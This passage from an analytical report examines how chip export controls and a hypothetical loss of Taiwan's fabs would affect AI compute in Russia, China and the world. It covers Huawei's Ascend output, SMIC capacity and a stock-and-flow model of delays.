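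### Russia's Elbrus and Baikal processors

Russia had two main families of domestic processors when it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. MCST designed Elbrus, and Baikal Electronics designed Baikal. TSMC made their current chips at 28 nm and was due to make the newest ones at 16 nm, but it stopped deliveries when sanctions began. In May, Britain sanctioned both companies, which also cut Baikal Electronics off from Arm, the British firm whose processor cores it used.

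The most advanced process that Russia's leading chipmaker, Mikron, ran in volume was 90 nm. MCST had already made one processor on that process, the Elbrus-2SM, with two cores running at 300 MHz. The 16 nm Elbrus-16C has sixteen cores running at 2 GHz. Its number of cores multiplied by clock speed is 53 times that of the Elbrus-2SM, not counting any improvement in the cores.

AI chips would lose even more, because they depend on fitting a huge number of arithmetic units onto the silicon. CSET's 2020 cost estimates imply that a circuit that fits 40 times on one 7 nm wafer would need about one and a half wafers at 90 nm.

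Russia struggled to move even the simplest stages of production home. The newspaper Vedomosti reported in 2024 that more than half of the Baikal processors packaged in Russia were defective. The government's 2022 plan aimed for domestic 28 nm production by 2030, which would restore only the older of the two processes the designers had lost.

Russia replaced the missing chips with imports. Bloomberg reported in January 2024 that the country had bought more than $1 billion of chips from American and European companies in the previous year, largely through intermediaries. Russian AI companies also had Nvidia chips from before the war. In June 2022 the internet company Yandex released a 100-billion-parameter language model it had trained on 800 A100s in 65 days.

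Russia and China fared differently mainly because of what they had before the cutoff. China's SMIC had FinFET production, immersion scanners and engineers with experience of modern processes, while Russia's Mikron was several generations behind. Russia's processors also competed poorly when TSMC still made them. In 2021, the state-controlled bank Sber tested servers with the 28 nm Elbrus-8C and found them far slower than Intel-based ones. Poor domestic sales would have made a new fab hard to pay for even without sanctions.

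### The rule of November 2026

Until recently, most Chinese designers could still legally use foreign foundries. A January 2025 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security presumed that any logic chip made at 16/14 nm or below was a controlled AI chip. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* links the rule to the diversion of TSMC's dies to Huawei.

*海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？* (郑, 2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper Economic Observer, describes three ways a designer could overcome the presumption. It could ask the US government to classify the chip as uncontrolled, or have either the foundry or an approved packaging company certify that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. That limit excluded the largest AI chips (Nvidia's A100 has 54 billion) but allowed phone processors, driver-assistance chips and smaller AI chips. Some companies adapted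 their designs to stay below it.

The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and removed the two certification routes for designers whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in mainland China. Government classification and individual export licences remain available to them. Chips from designers on an approved list, including Nvidia, Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek, are exempt from the presumption, but mainland companies cannot join the list.

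TSMC told staff to halt affected orders at 16 nm and below until the customer has a licence, according to two people quoted in The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Customers without a licence can generally use only 28 nm and 40 nm processes, and their chips may not include HBM or need advanced packaging, so designers cannot make up for an older process by adding better memory. The checks also cover orders placed through foreign subsidiaries and intermediaries. Samsung has also suspended some deliveries.

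The number of AI chips this affects is uncertain. One person with direct knowledge told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7 nm process before the rule, but Reuters could not verify the arrangements. Investors evidently expected damage, as shares in the AI chip designer Enflame fell 20% on the day the rule took effect and Biren's fell 25% six days later. Enflame said its production was normal.

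Phone processors are probably a larger part of the affected production. Most are made at 3 to 7 nm and had relied on transistor counts since 2025. The rule also covers the signal processors used in fast optical links. These processors have only a few billion transistors but need a 7 nm or 5 nm process. AI data centres use large numbers of these links, so a shortage of the processors could delay even systems whose AI chips came entirely from SMIC.

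Existing products are safer. ASR Microelectronics, which designs mobile communication chips, and SigmaStar, which designs video camera chips, said they had classifications and were still receiving advanced chips. A product director in Shenzhen told 郑 that ordinary consumer and car chips would probably get approval, but a delay of several months could disrupt launches in the first half of 2027.

### Whether Chinese fabs can absorb the orders

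Chinese fabs have almost no free capacity for the orders that foreign foundries have suspended. In the third quarter of 2026, SMIC used 97.3% of its capacity and Hua Hong used 102.9% of its rated capacity. Hua Hong's president said the company could not meet at least half of its orders. These figures cover mostly older processes. For advanced ones, the industry analyst 林美炳 told 郑 that nearly all production slots for the first half of 2027 were taken and that real growth would not come until the second half.

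The number of wafers involved could be large. Xiaomi's first 3 nm phone processor, released in 2025, has 19 billion transistors. At N+3's density it would cover at least 168 mm², and at the defect density assumed for Huawei's phone chips, a wafer would yield about 240 working dies. Making ten million processors a year would take 3,500 wafers per month, or 9–18% of China's estimated 7 nm-class output. SMIC could instead use those wafers to make enough Ascend 950 dies for about 500,000 H100-equivalents a year.

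Moving an existing design to SMIC often takes months and requires trial wafers. Fabs normally reserve about 5% of capacity for these wafers, but SMIC has been cutting back on them to fill urgent orders, so new customers may struggle to get even a prototype made.

Companies that moved to domestic suppliers early are in a better position. MetaX has largely completed a domestic supply chain for its C600 series, while some competitors are still moving new products to Chinese fabs. A supply-chain source expects Huawei to deliver most of China's AI chips in 2027, followed by Alibaba's T-Head. New production lines will not increase supply quickly, because most of the equipment in demand takes 16 to 24 months to arrive.

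China's fabs therefore cannot absorb all the suspended orders before the second half of 2027. Generous US licensing would reduce the problem, since most of the phone and car chips could then stay with TSMC or Samsung.

### Models trained on 12 nm and 14 nm chips

Chips from mature nodes have trained many important models, including some that were the best in the world at the time. In 2020, OpenAI trained GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter language model, on 12 nm V100s, using about 3 × 10²³ operations. Google researchers later estimated that 10,000 V100s would have needed about 15 days for this, with each chip doing 25 trillion useful operations per second, a fifth of its peak.

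China has trained models on still older technology. Its newest Sunway supercomputer uses processors that outside experts believe SMIC made at 14 nm. In 2022, researchers from Tsinghua University, Alibaba and other institutions described BaGuaLu, a software system for training mixture-of-experts models on the machine. They ran a model with 14.5 trillion parameters on 96,000 processors at slightly more than 10¹⁸ operations per second.

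At that speed, the machine could have performed GPT-3's training operations in less than four days. The experiment shows that 14 nm processors can work together on AI training at large scale, but it tested speed and did not train the model to a useful standard. The parameter count is also misleading, since each token passes through only a few of the experts.

The 96,000 processors had a combined peak of about 5.3 × 10¹⁸ 16-bit operations per second, equal to that of 5,400 H100s. The software used less than a fifth of that peak. Few countries would build a supercomputer for that much AI computing power if they had an alternative.

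### Models trained on 7 nm chips

The strongest example of a model trained on 7 nm chips is GPT-4, the leading model of early 2023. OpenAI has not published how it trained GPT-4, but SemiAnalysis reported that it used about 25,000 A100s for roughly three months. That is about 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

Huawei reached a similar scale with its own chips. In April 2025 it described Pangu Ultra, a model with 135 billion parameters trained on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascend chips. Training takes about six operations for each parameter on each token, which gives a total of 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly half of GPT-4's total.

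A month later Huawei described a mixture-of-experts version with 718 billion parameters, 39 billion of them active for each token. About 6,000 Ascend chips processed 1.46 million tokens per second and reached 30% of their peak speed. At that rate, training on 10 trillion tokens would take eleven weeks.

These figures come from Huawei's own papers. In July 2025 an anonymous analysis alleged that a smaller model in the family, Pangu Pro MoE, reused parameters from Alibaba's Qwen, which Huawei denied. The dispute does not concern the two larger models, but it is a reason to give more weight to results from companies that do not sell Ascend chips.

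DeepSeek's experience was much worse. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model, R2, on Ascends. DeepSeek never completed a successful training run on them, even with Huawei engineers at its office, so it went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Ascends only for inference. The newspaper's unnamed sources blamed unstable hardware, slow connections between chips and weaker software. Patel and colleagues also wrote that using Huawei's chips had delayed DeepSeek's next model.

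The older process cannot by itself explain DeepSeek's failure, because Huawei had already trained Pangu Ultra on more than 8,000 Ascend chips. Huawei's researchers could design a model around the weaknesses of their own chips and had years of practice with the software, whereas DeepSeek had built its methods around Nvidia's chips. A country that loses its usual chips would face the same problem in most of its laboratories at once.

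Outside users have since made progress. In June 2026 a Huawei-led team post-trained a 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek model on 1,000 Ascend 910Cs, according to James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. Post-training refines a model that has already been pretrained on a large body of text, and it usually needs much less computing power than pretraining. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, still thought at the time that Chinese chipmakers were succeeding at inference but struggling with training.

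More laboratories are now also trying the earlier stages. *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) surveys five models trained on Chinese chips. In November, China Telecom released Xing4.1-Preview, which it had pretrained on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs (Faisal, 2026, *China Telecom Open-Sources a 285B AI Model Trained Entirely on Huawei Chips*). The model has 285 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for each token.

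| Model | Year | Chips used for training | Parameters | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 10,000 V100s (estimate) | 175 billion | 3 × 10²³ |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | About 25,000 A100s (reported) | Not published | About 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Pangu Ultra | 2025 | 8,192 Ascends | 135 billion | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Xing4.1-Preview | 2026 | 8,192 Ascend 910Cs | 285 billion | Unknown |

China Telecom's cluster has a peak of about 6.4 × 10¹⁸ 16-bit operations per second. At 30% of that, it could repeat GPT-4's training in four months. By outside estimates, training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 25 times as much computation, which would take the same cluster eight years. Training a current leading model on 7 nm chips would therefore require far larger clusters than those used for the Ascend runs in the table.

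Such attempts may follow soon. Alibaba's chief executive said in November that its Qwen team was training its next model on T-Head's chips. DeepSeek plans to train its V5 model on Ascends, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), which relies on a Chinese newspaper's industry sources. V5 would be the more informative test, because DeepSeek reportedly tried and failed to train a model on Ascends in 2025.

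### Foreign supply behind the domestic results

Even a model trained without Nvidia chips can depend on foreign manufacturing. The 8,192 Ascend 910Cs used to train Xing4.1-Preview contain 16,384 logic dies and about 65,500 HBM stacks. Many of the dies may have come from TSMC, and most of the memory probably came from South Korea. The training run is good evidence that Huawei's chips and software work at this scale, but not that China could have built the cluster alone.

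Chinese companies could also rent chips they were not allowed to buy. According to 郑, they had planned or deployed training clusters abroad with nearly 100,000 chips in total, mainly Nvidia B200s. A laboratory could therefore experiment with Huawei's Ascend chips while training its most important models abroad.

The November rule also restricts this route. Foreign data centres now need a licence for chips they use to provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it processes. About 760 H100s would reach it. Data centres above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence for existing services.

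Some laboratories are already short of computing power. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that MiniMax's founder gave the company's new M4 model 50 points out of 100 and called limited computing power the biggest constraint on it. MiniMax says it made the model 55 times as efficient in two months by redesigning its software and its use of hardware. A gain of that size would offset a large hardware disadvantage, but the figure is the company's own, and competitors with better chips can adopt many of the same methods.

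Huawei, Russia and the Chinese laboratories were cut off while leading-edge production continued elsewhere, and all of them could draw on it. If the whole world lost Taiwan's fabs, there would be no new TSMC dies to divert and few new Nvidia chips to smuggle or rent. But Samsung and Intel would have EUV machines and normal access to spare parts, which SMIC never had. Huawei's three years without a new processor are therefore a poor guide to how long the rest of the world would need to recover.

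## Slower growth or a permanent drop in level

Chips that are already installed keep working after a cutoff, so a one-time drop in production and a lasting slowdown can look alike at first. A simple model of the installed stock shows how they diverge:

`next year's stock = (1 - retirement rate) × this year's stock + annual flow`

`annual flow = wafers × good chips per wafer × performance per chip`

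The retirement rate is the share of computing power that fails or that owners switch off each year. A cutoff can reduce all three factors in the second line at once. The result is a level effect if they then grow as fast as before, and a growth effect if they grow more slowly.

### Three paths for the world's stock

Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That total had tripled during the year, so sales in 2025 were about 13 million. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the combined computing power of newly sold chips had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. At that rate, sales in 2026 would be about 33 million, and the total would reach 53 million by the end of the year.

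The retirement rate is harder to estimate, and the 10% used here is an assumption. Published figures on chip lifetimes mostly don't measure when chips are retired. Epoch AI found that older generations of Nvidia chips tend to make up less than half of the total about four years after their introduction, but this is because newer chips outnumber and outperform them. Epoch AI also assumes that no one will train another frontier model on Nvidia's A100, but that doesn't mean owners have switched their A100s off, and they would have even less reason to do so after a cutoff.

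Suppose a cutoff begins at the end of 2026. On the constant-flow path, manufacturers keep making 33 million H100-equivalents a year. On the level-effect path, production in 2027 is a tenth of what it would have been and then grows 2.5-fold a year. On the growth-effect path, production keeps growing, but only 1.5-fold a year. The table shows the stock at the end of each year, in millions of H100-equivalents.

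| Year | No cutoff | Constant flow | Level effect | Growth effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 53 | 53 | 53 | 53 |
| 2027 | 130 | 81 | 56 | 97 |
| 2028 | 323 | 106 | 71 | 162 |
| 2030 | 2,020 | 148 | 233 | 398 |
| 2032 | 12,600 | 183 | 1,280 | 924 |

With a constant flow, the stock keeps growing for years, but more and more slowly, because retirements grow with it. It levels off when retirements equal the flow, at 330 million (33 million divided by 10%). A retirement rate of 20% would halve that limit, and a rate of 5% would double it.

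On the level-effect path, the stock still grows in the first year after 90% of new production is lost, because the 8 million H100-equivalents still produced that year exceed the 5.3 million that retire. In 2027 the stock on this path is little more than half as large as on the growth-effect path, but by 2032 it is larger.

The first column is a benchmark, not a forecast. AI companies' capital spending will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world economic output, and the largest cloud companies have been raising theirs by about 70% a year. Epoch AI argues that such growth cannot continue for long unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

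### Converting a drop into a delay

If the flow falls to a share `s` of its trend and then grows by a factor `g` each year, it regains the level it should have had after `n` years, where `s × gⁿ = 1`. Solving for `n` gives the delay:

`delay in years = ln(1 / remaining share) / ln(annual growth factor)`

With a remaining share of 4% and 2.5-fold annual growth, the delay is ln(1/0.04) / ln(2.5) = 3.22 / 0.92, or about 3.5 years. The delay stays the same as long as both paths grow at the same rate, even though the difference in H100-equivalents keeps widening.

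| Remaining share | 2.5-fold growth | 1.6-fold growth | 1.3-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8 years | 1.5 years | 2.6 years |
| 25% | 1.5 years | 2.9 years | 5.3 years |
| 10% | 2.5 years | 4.9 years | 8.8 years |
| 4% | 3.5 years | 6.8 years | 12.3 years |

The faster computing power grows, the shorter the delay caused by a given loss of production. If AI companies stopped increasing their spending, the computing power they buy would grow only as fast as chips become more cost-effective, which Epoch AI estimates at about 30% a year. The loss of 96% of production would then cause a delay of twelve years instead of three and a half.

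The choice of historical growth rate matters less. Epoch AI has also published growth rates of 2.3-fold a year for the stock of Nvidia chips since 2019 and 3.3-fold a year for the stock of all AI chips since 2022. With a 4% share, these rates give delays of 3.9 and 2.7 years.

We can check the formula against past sales. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 0.88 million H100-equivalents and Nvidia's at 23 million. Huawei's output is 3.8% of Nvidia's, so the formula puts it 3.6 years behind. According to Epoch AI's sales data, Nvidia produced about 0.27 million H100-equivalents in 2022 and 1.1 million in 2023, so it passed Huawei's present output a little over three years ago. The formula slightly overestimates the delay because Nvidia's output has grown faster than 2.5-fold a year since then.

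### China's output to 2030

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1 million H100-equivalents with Chinese HBM in 2028, roughly eight times the 2026 figure of about 0.12 million. Comparing the 2028 forecast with Huawei's 2026 total of 0.88 million would understate this growth, because that total also includes chips with stockpiled or smuggled HBM and chips with slower memory.

The table shows this domestic supply over time. For 2030 it uses Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, in which China has 18 times as much HBM capacity as at the end of 2026. Epoch AI gives no Nvidia figure for 2030, so the last row assumes that Nvidia's output keeps growing at the 2.1-fold annual rate Epoch AI estimates for 2026 to 2028. The delays are calculated with the same rate.

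| Year | Huawei with Chinese HBM | Nvidia | Huawei's share | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.12 million | 23 million | 0.5% | 7 years |
| 2028 | About 1 million | Nearly 100 million | 1% | 6 years |
| 2030 | 12–18 million | 440 million | 3–4% | 4–5 years |

On these figures, Huawei's domestic production is catching up in relative terms, but the absolute gap is widening. The cutoff has put China's production at a much lower level, and it is now growing unusually fast from there, so neither a level effect nor a growth effect describes the outcome well.

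The 2030 figures are much less certain than the others. Epoch AI calls them a rough calculation and had to guess the speed and memory of the chip Huawei will make that year. The 2028 estimates also have wide margins, but even at their extremes Nvidia produces more than 20 times as much as Huawei.

Nvidia's large advantage in usable HBM shrinks as Chinese memory makers build new lines, but its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from 2.7-fold to 9-fold between 2026 and 2028. China can reduce the HBM gap by building more factories, but it needs better chips to reduce the gap in computing power per gigabyte, and Huawei's older process limits how much its chips can improve.

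China's installed stock is large relative to its domestic production because it includes years of imports. If China holds about 10% of the world's computing power, in line with its share of deliveries since 2022, it has roughly 5 million H100-equivalents. Domestic production of 1 million a year would replace the 0.5 million retired in the first year and increase the stock by 10%. If production stayed constant, the stock would level off at 10 million.

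Imports can raise this level quickly without changing the growth rate. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), estimates that if Nvidia sold China three million H200s in one year, China would gain more computing power that year than it could produce annually until at least 2028 or 2029. When the sales stopped, the growth rate would again depend on Chinese factories.

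### Why growth is fast at first

Production grows quickly when a country opens its first lines, because each new line is large compared with existing capacity. According to the SemiAnalysis figures that Epoch AI uses, HBM capacity at the memory maker CXMT rises sixfold during 2026 but only 1.8-fold in each of the following two years.

The start of production exaggerates this effect. A line that opens in July delivers chips for only part of the year, and it takes about five months to turn a memory wafer into a finished AI chip. To account for these delays, Epoch AI cut its estimate of Huawei's domestic output in 2026 to a quarter of the unadjusted figure. The same lines will produce far more in 2027, even if CXMT adds no machines.

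Most of the increase in the 2030 scenario has similar causes. Output from Chinese HBM rises 100- to 150-fold in four years. In the scenario, additional memory wafers account for a factor of 18. Another factor of about two comes from the assumed 2030 chip, which does twice as many operations per gigabyte as the version of the Ascend 950DT that Epoch AI expects in 2026. The remaining factor of three to four probably comes mainly from better yields and running the lines all year.

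The scenario also requires memory capacity to grow faster after 2028 than CXMT alone is likely to manage. If CXMT increased its capacity tenfold between 2026 and 2030 and the smaller producer XMC kept pace, China would have slightly more than half of the memory the scenario assumes, and Huawei's output would be about 7–10 million H100-equivalents.

By that point logic wafers could become the limit. A wafer of Ascend 950 chips provides 12.5 H100-equivalents at a 35% yield. That figure would fall to about 12 with the 20% higher density expected of SMIC's next process and a 20% loss in packaging. Unless Huawei also improved the design, producing 12–18 million H100-equivalents a year would take 83,000 to 125,000 wafers per month, about as many as China hopes to have for all its advanced chips.

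SMIC's logic production has several large gains available, but each can happen only once:

| Change | Gain in output |
|---|---|
| From 20,000 to 100,000 wafers per month | 5-fold |
| From SMIC's 35% yield to the 67% assumed for TSMC | 1.9-fold |
| From N+3 to the denser N+4 process | 1.2-fold |
| All three | 11-fold |

An elevenfold increase takes less than three years at the world's recent growth rate. If China needed six years, its output would grow 1.5-fold a year.

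After that, growth would depend on building more fabs. World capacity at 7 nm and below is growing by about 13% a year from 2024 to 2028, according to figures from the industry association SEMI. China can exceed that rate while it is catching up, but not indefinitely, because fabs need equipment, engineers and customers. China can also switch wafers from phones and other products to AI chips. But AI chips may already use about half of SMIC's 7 nm-class wafers, so switching the rest would give a one-time increase that roughly doubles AI chip output.

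### The CFR forecast and Huawei's new roadmap

McGuire is more pessimistic about China's growth. Even on very aggressive assumptions, he expected Huawei's output to fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. On his median assumptions, the share would fall from below 3% in 2025 to 1% in 2027. He says China's growth is linear while its demand for computing power grows exponentially.

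The aggressive scenario assumes 0.8 million chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Their total computing power grows more slowly, from roughly 0.6 million H100-equivalents to 1.3 million and then 2.0 million, because the scenario replaces the Ascend 910C, worth about 0.77 H100s, with the Ascend 950, worth about half an H100. The nearly equal yearly increases in computing power result from this one switch to a weaker chip and would not recur in later years if Huawei's chips improved again.

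Huawei has done better than his median assumptions so far. Epoch AI puts Huawei's production at 800,000 chips in 2025, equal to his aggressive case, and at 1.5 million in 2026, halfway between his two cases. But much of this output was made with foreign dies and memory, which supports his view that Chinese factories could not have supplied it alone. He assumed 6.75 million Nvidia chips in 2026, while Epoch AI now estimates 5.9 million.

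Huawei has since moved up the launch of its Ascend 960 chips. McGuire's forecast relied on a roadmap that put the 960 in the fourth quarter of 2027. In September 2026 Huawei's rotating chairman, David Wang, said the 960DT would arrive in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Wang's new plan has annual upgrades through 2029.

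The earlier date may not lead to more computing power. Huawei admitted at the same event that it could not make enough chips to meet demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). As long as HBM limits production, the 960DT does not help much, because it also needs twice the memory.

Even after the memory shortage ends, a faster chip does not automatically raise the annual flow. Huawei wants the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, to be four times as fast as the 950. Unless the design improved, each chip would need about 3.3 times as much logic silicon. In the stock-and-flow model, each wafer would then yield less than a third as many chips, so the flow per wafer would rise by only 20%.

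A launch three quarters early is a level effect that could shorten China's delay by up to nine months if supply kept pace. To change the growth rate, Huawei would have to keep shortening the time between generations or get more computing power from each square millimetre.

### How much growth survives on a frozen process

Over the long run, improvements in the manufacturing process contribute less to growth than is often assumed. The chip density available to Nvidia rose about eightfold in the twelve years it took to move from 28 nm to 4 nm, or 1.19-fold a year. If this were the only source of growth to disappear, the world's growth rate would fall from 2.5-fold to 2.1-fold a year. Growth would be slower, but production would take four years to fall to half of its earlier trend.

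The other sources of growth would have to continue, however. Pilz and colleagues found that leading AI supercomputers also became about 2.5 times as fast each year, as the number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6-fold. Without denser transistors, performance per chip would still grow about 1.3-fold a year if designs kept improving and packages kept getting larger. But larger packages use more silicon, and the supply of wafers is growing by far less than 60% a year. AI companies have so far been able to buy a rising share of that supply.

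Stacking logic dies adds little because each layer uses its own wafer area, so better designs are the main way to get more from the same silicon. In *The Accelerator Wall*, Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019) examined how much better designs can improve accelerators, which are chips specialised for one kind of work. They used the datasheets of thousands of chips to model how much of an improvement better transistors could explain, then attributed the rest to specialisation.

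"The Accelerator Wall" separates the gains from chip specialisation from the gains from better transistors in video decoders, graphics processors, neural networks on reprogrammable chips and Bitcoin miners. In the mature applications, most of the continuing progress came from better transistors, while the gains from specialisation flattened out. This is clearest in Bitcoin mining, where a chip repeats one fixed calculation. Once engineers have removed everything the calculation doesn't need, they can improve the chip little until they get smaller or faster transistors.

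Designers have a limited number of ways to improve a chip. They can run more operations in parallel, which requires more transistors. They can simplify the operations, for example by using shorter numbers, or build circuits for particular steps and keep data closer to those circuits. If the calculation and the number of transistors stay fixed, each improvement leaves fewer options for the next. Fuchs and Wentzlaff call the point where these gains run out the "accelerator wall."

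Unlike Bitcoin miners, AI researchers can change the calculation their chips perform. Nvidia has been able to keep shortening its number formats because neural networks tolerate less precise arithmetic, whereas a Bitcoin miner has to compute exactly the right answer. Mixture-of-experts models also avoid much of the arithmetic that older models needed. New algorithms can therefore raise the performance limit of a given manufacturing process, although number formats are already down to 4 bits and cannot be halved many more times.

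*Defying Moore* offers a second reply. The simulated gains of its Galileo design suggest that today's chips are still some distance from the wall. But even a 2.5-fold gain equals only one year of growth at the recent world rate, and a company can switch from a general-purpose to a specialised design only once.

Evidence from actual chips supports both sides. Nvidia gained 50% in the B300 by replacing 64-bit units, which was a lot for one upgrade, but the next design has fewer such units to remove. On 7 nm-class processes, 4-bit operations per square millimetre rose 1.7-fold from the A100 to the Ascend 950, or only 9% a year. McGuire considers the Ascend 910B and 910C already among the most powerful 7 nm chips ever made and expects further gains to become increasingly difficult.

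If design gains were 9% a year and wafer production rose 13% a year, output would grow 1.23-fold annually. With design gains of 30%, it would grow 1.47-fold. A country that stayed on the same process permanently could expect its output to grow about 1.2- to 1.5-fold a year after the initial expansion. This would be very fast for most industries but is well below the current growth of AI computing power.

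### Rebuilding after the loss of Taiwan

If the whole world lost Taiwan's fabs, the toolmakers would survive and process technology would eventually advance again. The delay would then depend mainly on how long annual production took to return to its level before the cutoff. If that took five years and growth then resumed at the old rate, production would remain five years behind its earlier trend. The supply that survived the first year would determine the size of the installed stock during the recovery.

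Estimates of how long rebuilding would take range from a few years to more than a decade. Optimists point out that Samsung can make 3 nm chips, that Nvidia has used Samsung's fabs before and that revenue from high demand would pay for new fabs. They see the delay as a series of manageable steps in which chip designers would have to outbid other customers, adapt their designs, get new masks made, solve the first yield problems and wait for additional fabs.

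Pessimists put more weight on people and suppliers. TSMC's engineers know how to achieve high yields on difficult processes, and much of this knowledge is not written down. ASML and other toolmakers station specialists near TSMC's fabs. If these people could not leave Taiwan, a company might finish a new fab in three years and still be unable to run it at full capacity. Samsung and Intel use materials and components from Taiwan, so their output could fall as well.

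In the most pessimistic forecasts, world production falls to early-2000s levels for about fifteen years. These forecasts predate TSMC's production of 4 nm-class chips in Arizona, which shows that a fab outside Taiwan can match Taiwanese yields. The fab might not be able to do so without help from Taiwan, however, so a long delay remains possible.

The three paths below assume a flow of 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and a cutoff at the end of that year. The surviving share is the 2027 flow as a percentage of the 2026 flow, counting both leading-edge and mature fabs. In each path, the flow then grows at a constant annual rate until it returns to its 2026 level, and 2.5-fold a year after that. The retirement rate is again 10%, and stocks are in millions of H100-equivalents.

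| | Optimistic | Middle | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surviving share | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| Years until the flow regains its 2026 level | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Stock at the end of 2027 | 58 | 53 | 49 |
| Stock at the end of 2029 | 96 | 63 | 45 |
| Stock at the end of 2031 | 358 | 102 | 47 |

The optimistic path is probably too high for 2027. It requires 10 million H100-equivalents in the first year, when TSMC's Arizona dies would have no large packaging plant nearby and most designs would not yet work on Samsung's or Intel's processes.

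The pessimistic path is also hard to justify if the damage is limited to Taiwan. Annual production on that path is only 1.7 million in 2027 and stays below 4 million until 2030. Samsung could supply about 4 million a year by using 50,000 wafers per month to make Nvidia's A40, an existing 8 nm chip. Production would stay as low as in the pessimistic path only if governments reserved those wafers for other uses or the war also disrupted South Korea.

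Mature fabs could therefore supply much of the middle path's flow of 5 million in 2027, 8 million in 2028 and 13 million in 2029. The A40 could cover most of the first year if Samsung restarted production quickly. After about two years, a new 7 nm-class design could supply 14 million a year from the same number of wafers. That is more than twice the number needed to replace retiring chips, so the stock would grow even if no leading-edge fab had reopened.

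Some of the lost time could be recovered later. Chip design, memory and packaging would keep improving during the outage. If these gains made chips 30% better each year, they would compound to a factor of 3.7 after five years. Once new leading-edge fabs opened, production could jump by up to that factor, which would reduce a five-year delay to about three and a half years. Losing TSMC's research staff would lengthen the delay, because the next processes would arrive later.

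Chips in transit would reduce the shortfall in the first months. Epoch AI assumes that roughly three months pass between a chip's sale and its use in a data centre. At the end of 2026, about 11 million H100-equivalents could be between sale and use, and owners could still install those that had already left Taiwan.

### Assumptions that change the answer

For China, everyone else's growth rate matters as much as its own. The table shows Huawei's output in 2035 as a share of Nvidia's, starting from 15 million H100-equivalents for Huawei in 2030 (the middle of Epoch AI's optimistic range) and 100 million for Nvidia in 2028.

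| Huawei's growth after 2030 | Nvidia grows 1.5-fold a year after 2028 | Nvidia grows 2.1-fold a year after 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold a year | 3.3% | 0.3% |
| 1.5-fold a year | 6.7% | 0.6% |
| 2.1-fold a year | 36% | 3.4% |

If Nvidia's output grew 2.1-fold a year until 2035, it would reach 18 billion H100-equivalents, which is hard to imagine without a transformed economy. Growth of 1.5-fold a year is more plausible over so long a period. If Huawei also grew at that rate, its share would stay at 6.7%, and the cutoff would permanently lower its output without slowing its growth. Even so, a 6.7% share at that growth rate would put Huawei almost seven years behind.

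Growth of 2.1-fold on a frozen process would require China to keep adding wafers much faster than the rest of the industry, so the 36% in the table is better evidence of how sensitive the result is than of what Huawei might achieve.

The estimated delay also depends on how computing power is measured. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output with Chinese HBM will be 1% of Nvidia's in 2028 by peak arithmetic but 3.2% by memory bandwidth. At 2.1-fold annual growth, those shares correspond to delays of 6.2 and 4.6 years. Memory bandwidth is the more relevant measure for generating text, but it leaves out Nvidia's better software, which makes more of each chip's peak speed usable.

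The assumption that China's process stays frozen is the least predictable. Epoch AI expects China to develop its own advanced lithography machines only after 2030. If Chinese fabs could use them at scale by 2035, the gap in transistor density might stop widening or begin to shrink, and the growth effect would end after a few years. If the machines took until 2045, even a small difference in growth would have accumulated for nearly two decades. If China grew 1.3-fold a year and the rest of the world 1.5-fold, China's share would halve about every five years.
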